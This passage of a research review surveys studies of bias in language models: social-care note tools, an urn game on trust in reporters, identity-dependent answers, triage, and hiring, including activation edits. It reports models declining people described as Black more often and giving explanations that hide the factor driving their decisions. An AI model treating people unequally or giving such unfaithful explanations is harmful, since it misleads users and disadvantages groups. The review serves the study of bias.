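The students' comments describe omissions that a word count would probably miss. Summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother. Another summary did not mention the sexual abuse that a woman had described at length, possibly because developers train models to avoid such subjects. A Black speaker recalled few positive encounters with white people while growing up, and one summary described the speaker as having a "hatred for white people".

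*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied diagnosis rather than summaries, using 50 short cases written so that the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model each listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of every case, ten times per version. The researchers combined each set of ten lists into one.

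At a medium temperature setting, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini. When the lists differed, they usually did so by one or two diagnoses out of five. But the paper does not report how much two sets of ten lists for the same version would differ. Random variation explains some of the difference, because the male and female lists grew less alike as the researchers raised the temperature. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the effect of sex.

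In another experiment, the models had to guess the sex of a patient whose case did not mention it. All four always chose female for psychiatry cases and male for cardiology cases. When the researchers allowed them to decline, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases. That option does not help with care records, which normally state the person's gender.

Neither study shows which version of a summary or diagnosis is right. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, by contrast, measured accuracy against the hospital's discharge diagnosis. The researchers swapped the gender in 50 real heart patients' notes, collected 10,000 responses from GPT-4o, and found significant differences in accuracy.

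### AI notes in social work

Social workers already use language models to write records. Parker writes that one tool alone was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. Its researchers held 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that commented on the study. Most interviewees were social workers, and the rest included council managers and technical experts.

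The tools do a different job from the models in Rickman's test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* explains that they record a conversation and turn it into a written note, and that some can also summarise the note or make recommendations. A fact that a tool leaves out of the note never enters the record, so no later summary can include it.

Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the interviews in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most social workers said that the tools saved time, from a few minutes to half the time they spent on documents. Several said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them. But even the most enthusiastic had seen errors. One tool added suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed them before filing the note.

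Social workers also reported problems with emphasis and wording. One wanted a note to focus on the parents' intense arguments and the child's distress, but it contained details about the weather or a pet. Another called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. These accounts come from interviews, so they don't establish how often such problems occur.

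### Who checks the notes

The councils made social workers responsible for checking and correcting the notes, but there was little agreement on what a proper check involves. Some took two minutes to look for obvious errors, while others went through every line and saved no time. CELCIS reports that no interviewee admitted to leaving errors in their own notes, but some had seen apparent AI errors in colleagues' notes.

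Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, described a stricter system at the same webinar. Staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it, and their managers also check that records are personal to the family. Morgan said that a pilot saved up to nine hours a week and that records have become more detailed and accurate.

Human review also matters to the public. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,127 carers in England, who read about a needs assessment with notes taken by hand, by AI with a social worker's review, or by AI with no mention of a review. Jed Meers, who presented the results at the webinar, said that attitudes worsened sharply on almost every measure when the description mentioned no review. When a social worker reviewed the notes, carers rated the AI process higher than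 handwritten notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

A social worker reviewing a record can find a false statement more easily than a gender bias. They were at the conversation, so they can recognise an invented remark. But a vague phrase such as "health complications" is accurate, and the social worker never sees what the tool would have written about a man. Parker similarly says that a small but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than an inaccuracy. Finding it requires comparing many records, which is a job for the council or the supplier.

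Few councils seem to have made such comparisons. According to CELCIS, a few did detailed evaluations involving people with experience of care, but most focused on time saved. Many had bought the tools because they were short of staff and money, which also left them little to spend on testing. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Rules also vary. Some councils ban the tools for statutory work, and some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children.

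These findings don't show that the old notes were better. Parker says that a responsibly used tool may produce notes as good as those of an overstretched social worker. Rickman measured the models against a standard of equal treatment, not against summaries written by people, who may also describe men and women differently.

### From a summary to a decision about care

Rickman's experiment tested for gender bias in small models from 2024, using portraits of no more than 500 words. LSE, Rickman's university, said in its announcement *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) that it is unclear which models councils use. The Ada Lovelace Institute used interviews to study tools in use but did not measure gender bias. Neither study examined how summaries affected decisions about care.

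Rickman argues that unequal summaries could lead to unequal care, because councils allocate services by need. That is plausible, but a social worker also meets the person, which may correct a misleading summary, though Rickman doubts it would do so completely. Some studies measure decisions, but they ask the model to make them, so they do not show what a person would decide after reading a model's summary. For example, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the outputs from five commercial models.

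To test whether the differences between Gemma's summaries affect decisions about care, researchers could give each social worker one of its two summaries of the same record, chosen at random, and ask how many hours of care the person needs. They would also have to swap the names and pronouns in half of the summaries, as the news studies swapped outlets' names. Otherwise, a difference in hours could come from the social workers' own views of men and women rather than from what the model wrote.

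## Reports and questions from people described differently

The way a person is described can change how much weight a model gives to what they report. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a game in which they could calculate what each report was worth. They tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in ten configurations. Each configuration was a model set to a particular level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

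### The urn game

The game has two urns. Suppose that 80% of the chips in the red urn are red and 80% of those in the blue urn are blue. All the chips in a round come from one urn, and the model has to estimate the probability that it is the red one. The model sees one chip. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour, which the model cannot check. The participant reports truthfully 80% of the time, but the prompt does not give this figure. The model has to state how reliable it thinks the participant is, explain why, and then update its estimate.

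Leaving aside the model's own chip, suppose both urns are equally likely at the start. If the chip comes from the red urn, the participant reports red by drawing a red chip and telling the truth or by drawing a blue chip and misreporting it. The probability of a red report is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the chip comes from the blue urn, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A red report should therefore raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 68%.

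More generally, if p is the share of red chips in the red urn and q is the reporter's reliability, a red report is worth

ℓ(q) = log [((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) ÷ (p − q(2p − 1))]

This is the amount that the report adds to the log-odds of the red urn (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the blue urn). With p at 0.8 and an even start, the formula gives these results:

| Reliability the model assigns | Probability of the red urn after a red report |
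|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 20% |

A report with a reliability of 1 is as informative as a chip the model saw itself. A reliability of 0 is just as informative, because the reporter always names the wrong colour. At 0.5 the report gives no information, so the model's estimate stays where it was.

The researchers varied how the prompt described the reporter. The 22 descriptions included the plain "another participant", irrelevant traits such as being left-handed, single words for race or nationality, and combinations such as "a Black male professor" or "a white elementary school girl". Each configuration played 30 sessions per description, for 6,600 sessions in total. The urns and chips varied at random, independently of the description.

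### Declining and distrusting

Arnold and colleagues count a reliability answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter. In every configuration, at most 1.4% of answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6, whereas many should fall just above 0.5 if declining were only an extreme form of distrust. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which could have encouraged the models to use it. Without that definition, models declined less often, but 11.7% of answers were still exactly 0.5 and none fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The models declined to assess 27% of reporters described as Black and 3% of those described as white.

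An answer of 0.5 can be rational, because the model has no record of the reporter's honesty and would average 0.5 if it considered every level of reliability equally likely. The fault is making this assumption for some descriptions and not others. In the most striking comparison, a model declined 13% of the time when the reporter had no description, 17% for a white elementary-school boy and 77% for a Black one. Each figure comes from only 30 sessions. In a separate run with 60 sessions per group, GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort declined 55% of the time for Black pupils and 20% for white ones, a smaller but still clear gap.

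### What the declined reports cost

The average reliability a model gives to a type of reporter depends on π, the share of sessions in which it declines, and d, its average trust in the other sessions:

Average reliability = (1 − π) × d + π × ½ = d − Δ

Δ = π × (d − ½)

Arnold and colleagues call Δ the *invisibilization deficit*. Each decline lowers the reporter's reliability from d to one half, and this happens in a share π of sessions. These are the results for Luna at high effort, with 150 sessions in each group:

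| | Described as Black | Described as white |
|---|---|---|
| Declined (π) | 46% | 9% |
| Average trust when assessed (d) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Loss per decline (d − ½) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Deficit (Δ) | 0.162 | 0.027 |
| Average reliability over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The deficits use unrounded figures. With the urns in the example above, a red report would raise a 50% prior to 67% on average if the reporter is white and to 61% if the reporter is Black. The correct figure is 68%.

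An audit that dropped the declined sessions would compare 0.85 for Black reporters with 0.81 for white ones and conclude that Luna slightly favours Black reporters. Including those sessions shows a disadvantage of 0.094 for Black reporters. They lose 0.135 more than white reporters because of declines, but the extra trust they receive when Luna does assess them offsets part of that loss. For the two male professors, the effects cancelled out. Luna declined the Black professor 27% of the time and the white one 10%, yet both had an average reliability of 0.77. An audit therefore needs to report declines and trust separately.

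The extra trust in Black reporters could be misleading, because Luna may have declined to rate those it would have trusted least, which would make the average for the rest too high. The researchers tested this by removing either the highest or the lowest ratings of white reporters until both groups had lost the same share of sessions. The advantage for Black reporters ranged from 0.010 to 0.092, so it remained positive even under the least favourable assumption.

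Many fairness tests ask a model questions about social groups and count a refusal as a fair answer. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silenced Biases* that this creates a false sense of fairness. They made models refuse less by altering their internal activations, and found unfair preferences that the models' ordinary answers had concealed. In the urn game, the assessments Luna did make slightly favoured Black reporters, so a preference hidden by refusals may not be hostile.

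Refusing can also protect a group from some abuse. According to *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models refuse harmful requests targeting a marginalised group, such as transgender people, more often than those targeting men. In the urn game, however, a model that refuses discards the person's evidence.

### How the models differed

The table covers every configuration that answered normally. The last column is the deficit for Black reporters minus the deficit for white ones.

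| Configuration | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white | Extra loss for Black reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.057 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.017 |
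| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.032 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0 |

Luna is the only model in the table with a large racial gap in declines. Terra either trusted a reporter completely or declined, and it declined white reporters more often. Haiku declined about three quarters of each group, so it lost a lot of information, but almost equally from both. Opus never declined in 1,320 sessions. It trusted everyone more than the true reliability of 0.8 justified, and it trusted Black reporters slightly more than white ones.

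Claude Fable 5.1 is missing from the table because its safety system blocked 54% of the sessions before the model wrote anything. It blocked 66% of sessions with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white reporter. The problem appeared in products from both companies, but not in every product.

Like mentioning race, describing a reporter as left-handed or tall made models decline more often than giving no description. Part of the effect seems to come from mentioning any trait at all, since the model could then be accused of using that trait.

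Higher reasoning effort widened Luna's racial gap from 21 to 39 percentage points in the comparison that held gender and status constant. Its overall decline rate was 31% with low effort and 30% with high, so the extra reasoning mostly shifted declines from white reporters to Black ones. Sonnet's overall decline rate rose from 8% to 23%, while Terra's fell from 39% to 33%. Higher effort therefore does not solve the problem, though it does not always worsen it.

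### The words that trigger a decline

The models' written explanations suggest that a rule about fairness did not cause the declines, since such a rule should apply to every word for the same group. At high effort, Luna mentioned identity in 65% of its explanations for declining a "Black" participant. It declined an "Indigenous" participant 67% of the time, more often than for any other single word for race or nationality, but mentioned identity in only 3% of those explanations, so "Indigenous" is usually an unstated factor.

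The researchers also ran the OpenAI models in Spanish. The explanations for declining never mentioned *negro*, the Spanish word for "Black", but they mentioned *afrodescendiente* ("of African descent") in 70% of cases and *indígena* ("Indigenous") in 37%. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to treat certain words, rather than the groups they describe, as sensitive. These figures are based on what the explanations mention, not how often the models declined, so they are better evidence about the models' justifications than about their decisions.

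Models also sometimes gave similar explanations for opposite decisions. Luna wrote that it would not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession and that it had no independent information about his honesty, then set his reliability at 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant but saw no reason to discount their word, and set their reliability at 0.9.

### Two instructions that made matters worse

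A developer who noticed a model declining reports might try to correct it in the prompt. Arnold and colleagues tried two such instructions on Luna at low effort. One was a warning that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". A sensible response would be to trust everyone slightly less, and Luna's average trust did fall from 0.83 to 0.77 when it assessed a reporter. But it also declined far more often, with the rate rising from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 points.

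The other instruction told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter like any other participant. Luna then declined 63% to 93% of the reporters in each group, including those with no description. Such an instruction can narrow the gap between groups, but only by making the model ignore most reporters. A similar instruction about outlets' reputations also failed in the news experiments.

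### Scoring the model against the truth

The researchers got better results by changing the game. The same participant reported a new chip in each of twelve rounds, and the program scored the reliability that the model stated:

Score = 1 − (stated reliability − truth)²

Truth is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. With a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time, a model that always states 0.8 earns an average of 0.84 per round, and one that always states 0.5 earns 0.75.

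Scoring alone did not help most models. When Luna at low effort was never told whether the reports were true, it declined in 97% to 100% of first rounds and stayed at 0.5 throughout. Its average without scoring had been 0.81. An answer of 0.5 scores 0.75 whether or not the report is true, so it is the safest choice for a model that gets no feedback. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters under these rules. Haiku declined fewer than before, and Opus did not change.

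In another version, the program showed the model the participant's chip after every round. Luna's stated reliability began at 0.51 and climbed to 0.76, with no detectable difference between Black and white reporters in any round. Its updates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as

(true reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2)

The estimate is one half before any reports, and 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71, after four true reports out of five. In four of the five configurations tested this way, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 by the last rounds. Opus got there by lowering its trust in both reporters as false reports appeared, starting from 0.90 for the Black reporter and 0.82 for the white one.

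This remedy works only if the same person reports repeatedly and someone checks the reports. Luna, Terra and Sonnet declined 80% to 100% of reporters in the first round, so someone who reports only once would fare worse under this system than in the original game with Luna.

### From urns to triage and moderation

The urn game uses invented inputs, and some of its features may encourage models to decline. The reporter sounds doubtful ("My chip this round came up red, for what it's worth"), and the prompt requires a reliability figure, which a nurse or a content moderator would rarely ask for. The reporter's description is irrelevant by design, whereas a patient's age or sex can matter to a diagnosis.

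When nobody asks for a figure, a model may rely on sources that it has good reason to ignore. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. All three models moved towards the suggested answer, even when it came from the dog. Two of them still did so when the prompt said that the source was never right, or was right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options.

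In the urn game, by contrast, the prompt took the model through the calculation in stages, so in nine of the ten configurations the final estimates closely matched the reliability the model had stated. A triage assistant that wrote "I cannot judge this patient's honesty" might still be influenced by what the patient told it. The urn game therefore shows that a description can change a model's explicit judgement of a person, but it does not show how much weight the model would give that person's words in an ordinary conversation.

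Tests with medical cases suggest that models seldom refuse outright. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) added invented first names to details from real visits to a Boston emergency department and had five models assign an urgency level. Only 5 of more than 374,000 responses were unreadable. However, an urgency level does not show how much the model relied on the patient's account of the symptoms.

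Swapping the patient's gender and name changed the urgency level in up to 43.8% of pairs, but much of that figure is probably random variation. The model with the 43.8% rate gave different levels to 63.5% of pairs even when the researchers removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions of a case practically the same. The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. When DeepSeek-V3.1's answers differed, the female version received the lower urgency 2.15 times as often as the male one. For chest pain, the female version received the lower urgency in 91 pairs and the male version in 10.

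Simple instructions did not reliably help here either. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to be fair increased its rate of changed answers from 9.9% to 38.1%, although some of that increase may be random. The same approach left Gemini 3 Flash's rate at 11.7% but made the changes less one-sided.

In other medical tests, the way a patient was described could lead to more attention. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

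The closest medical evidence on credibility comes from *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), which tested stigmatising language in clinical notes. Language that cast doubt on a patient's symptoms harmed models' treatment decisions more than language that blamed or insulted the patient, and the decisions got worse as the number of such sentences grew. The writer of these notes gives the model a reason to distrust the patient, even if a bad one, whereas in the urn game the model has only a description of the person.

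None of these studies tested moderation, where a model might have to decide whether to believe a user who reports a post. The scoring remedy may work better in moderation than in triage, because some users file many reports and human reviewers later check them, while an emergency patient may come only once.

### Answers that change with the person asking

A person's identity may also affect the information they get from a model. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether earlier conversation with a user changes a model's answer to a question that should have the same answer for everyone. The study used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The participants had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics.

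The researchers added a fixed question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it next. They wrote at least 100 questions on each of five subjects: medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. One question was whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor. A physician confirmed that the answers to the medical questions should not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) answered the salary questions with a dollar amount and the others with yes or no.

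For each question, the researchers tested whether answers differed between groups. The models gave Black and white users, or women and men, significantly different answers to more than half of the questions on some subjects. Several differences also had a consistent direction:

| Subject | Differences |
|---|---|
| Medical | Both models tended to advise non-white users to seek care more often than white users, except users of mixed ethnicity. They advised older users to do so less often than younger ones. |
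| Political | Answers leaned more liberal for women and for Hispanic and non-binary users, and more conservative for Black and older users. |
| Salary | Both models suggested less for non-white users. Llama suggested more for women than for men. |

With thousands of conversations, even small differences can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap for ethnicity and gender was just over $400 a year. The researchers also chose the versions of the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, so its answers were easier to change.

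The experiment was not a paired test either, because the conversations before the shared final question came from different people and differed in subject as well as style. Some users may also have stated their identity. The way users talk, which the title emphasises, is therefore only one possible explanation for the results.

### Topic matters more than identity

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with three other models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection. They recorded the models' actual answers instead of the probability of a yes. Many differences between groups were again significant, but small. Where salary gaps were significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. On the other subjects, the groups furthest apart received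 different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50.

Individual conversations made a much larger difference, of up to $20,000 in suggested salary. The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor. Llama suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. The researchers also measured how far apart Gemma 3's suggestions were, on average, for pairs of users:

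| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same social group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different social groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic receive suggestions that differ by almost $1,500 on average. A different topic adds more than $170 to that difference and a different group adds $14 or less, so neither factor explains most of the variation.

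The models could also infer little about the users. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed seven characteristics of each user from the PRISM conversations. Only its guesses of gender and English proficiency were better than always naming the most common group.

Topic can still produce unequal treatment, because groups often discuss different things. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary suggestions. Kearney and colleagues had found lower suggestions for older users, so the direction of this effect varies across studies. Topic explains only part of the unequal treatment, since adding it to the statistical model reduced the influence of users' characteristics by a median of about 14%. An instruction not to base advice on any user characteristic helped only with the political questions.

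*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of conveying a user's race: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label. The study covered 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. When the cue was an earlier conversation, the models identified Black users as Black less than 2% of the time, and average answers to Black and white users hardly differed.

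Dialect and explicit labels produced larger differences, but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues produced differences in opposite directions. In 32% of cases, a test using only one cue would have shown racial bias in a different direction from the majority of cues. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that real conversations led to different conclusions than names or labels did, and warned that very explicit labels may exaggerate the effect.

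These results weaken the idea that a model works out who the user is and then adjusts its answer. OLMo 2, which Tonneau and colleagues also tested, never identified users as Black from their use of African American English, yet its answers changed more with that dialect than the other models' did. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that hedged phrasing, such as "Maybe we could", had large and consistent effects on answers, while the name in the sign-off made little difference. Removing names from prompts would therefore leave much of the variation in answers in place.

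### The same symptoms in a patient's words

The salary and political studies measured consistency, while *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) measured accuracy. The researchers had a model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases three times, in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who drew on family, tradition and metaphor. A separate model checked that each retelling kept all the original facts. Twelve open models then chose an answer for each retelling.

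Every model did worse on the versions written in the patients' voices, and the average error rate rose from 36.5% to 46.2%. In the clinical version of one dementia case, the patient had no hallucinations. In the patient's version, this became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most models chose the right disease from the clinical version, but from the patient's version most treated the denial as a symptom and chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations.

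The patients' accounts differed from the clinical ones in more than voice. They were more than twice as long and often added details such as home remedies. But the gap was about the same for shorter and longer accounts, and it did not grow with the amount of added medical detail. The tested models were also fairly small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Also asking them to reason step by step raised this to 22%. Having the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case, then answer from the rewritten version alone, was more effective. This cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points and made answers to the patients' accounts more accurate, although the rewrites sometimes included invented but plausible details.

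## Hiring, loan and admission decisions with unstated factors

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used paired tests on 111 real résumés from IT workers to see whether race and gender affect a model's hiring decisions. Each résumé appeared with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and models decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring.

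### What company details changed

The simple test contained little besides the résumé and the instruction. The realistic test added details an employer might paste into a prompt: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the share of Black candidates accepted minus the share of white candidates accepted, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured white candidates.

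| Model | Simple test (points) | With details from Meta (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |

An employer who ran only the simple test would have concluded that the instructions worked. With the company details, every model favoured Black candidates, and most also favoured women, by a smaller margin. Details from the carmaker General Motors and the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Passages about diversity on Meta's page could have explained the result, but the three commercial models showed gaps of similar size after the researchers deleted those passages.

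Stricter screening may explain part of the change. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test but 40% with Meta's details, and Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 54%. These two models also developed the largest gaps. A name can change a decision only when it is already close, and a model that accepts nearly everyone makes few close decisions. But strictness is not the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of candidates even in the simple test and showed almost no gap there. Whatever the cause, the simple test is a poor guide to real hiring, because employers usually interview a small share of applicants.

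Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer cut Gemini's gap from 8.4 points to 0.1 when the prompt included Meta's details. Karvonen and Marks describe this as eliminating the bias in the commercial models, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.8 points in their results. Both gaps widened when the prompt said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

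No instruction was best for every model. With Meta's details, an instruction warning against discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups left Mistral with a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 13.0 to 14.9 for the other three instructions. The same instruction left Gemini with a gap of 10.8 points, twice the gap with an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. Every prompt contained an instruction, so the results don't show how much bias the instructions removed.

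### One résumé, two explanations

Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". The résumé described about 20 years of IT work, mostly for the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude's two explanations listed similar strengths and raised two of the same concerns, the government background and the format of the résumé. Claude recommended interviewing Williams because it concluded that the skills were transferable, but rejected Baker because it concluded that the concerns probably kept him out of the top tier.

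Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and a manager reading it would have no reason to suspect that the name affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of them in the other commercial models' explanations. Models in the urn game also gave similar reasons for opposite judgements of a reporter.

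### Editing the model's internal values

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model instead of the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some information corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. For example, shifting activations along one direction can make the model process a text more like one about a Black candidate, and shifting them the opposite way more like one about a white candidate. The researchers looked for the directions that represent race and gender and neutralised them.

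They started with 116 short invented scenarios from an earlier study, filled in with people of different races and genders. For race, they calculated the average activation for each group at every layer. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. Scaling the result to a length of 1 gave the race direction, u. They then found the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

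b = ½ × (m₁ · u + m₂ · u)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two group averages, and the dot means the position of an activation along u. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, (5.5, 3), and only the first encodes race. If the group averages for that number are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, so the edit subtracts 1.5 from 5.5 and leaves (4, 3). The edit sets every candidate's first number to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The real edit does this for race and gender at every layer and every position in the text. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint worked for two of the models but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

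The researchers tested the edit in three situations. The first used names and Meta's details. The second also used Meta's details, but signalled race only through membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The third used names, General Motors' details and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The figures are the gaps in favour of Black candidates before and after the edit.

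| Model | Meta, names | Meta, colleges | General Motors, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

The edit worked far better than the instructions, even though its directions came from short invented scenarios rather than résumés. The college results matter most in practice, because an employer can delete names but can hardly delete education. A college might signal prestige or region as well as race, but an edit built from race and gender removed most of the gap, which suggests that race was a large part of it.

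Averages over four instructions can hide errors in opposite directions. With one of the instructions, Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the mostly white colleges by 4.5 percentage points after the edit. Each group had only about 220 applications, so that gap is about ten decisions.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also changed acceptance rates. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Mistral's rate for white candidates stayed at about 33%, while its rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to match. Closing the gap does not determine how many people get an interview, so an employer who used the edit would need to check the acceptance rate too.

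Only someone with access to a model's internal values can make this edit, which rules out most customers of commercial models. The edit also requires knowing which factor to remove.

### Perceived competence inside the model

A model might treat groups equally in a test and still represent them differently internally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in three small open models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. They averaged each model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences written by novices. A person's expertise score is their position along the resulting direction.

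To check that the score tracked competence, the researchers asked questions about 20 occupations and added that the user worked either in that occupation or in an unrelated one. The relevant occupation nearly always raised the score. But the score also changed when the prompt gave only the user's race, gender or income, in ways that varied by model. Gemma-2 2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the models' answers differed by income but hardly by race or gender.

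The researchers then used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks and pushed the models' activations along the expertise direction:

| Model | Hired, pushed towards novice | Hired, no change | Hired, pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can therefore affect hiring, but the models hired each group at similar rates despite giving them different expertise scores. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests may miss biases that could surface under other conditions. The simple hiring test partly supports this, since its equal results disappeared when the prompt changed. However, Fuentes and Mueller did not show that the internal differences they found ever lead to unequal hiring. It is also doubtful what the score means for Llama, because the candidates it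 rejected often scored higher than those it accepted.

### Searching for factors that nobody chose in advance

Both studies began with a list of factors to test. Arcuschin and colleagues instead built a program that proposes its own factors, tests them and discards those the model openly uses. The program works with any model that answers questions, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

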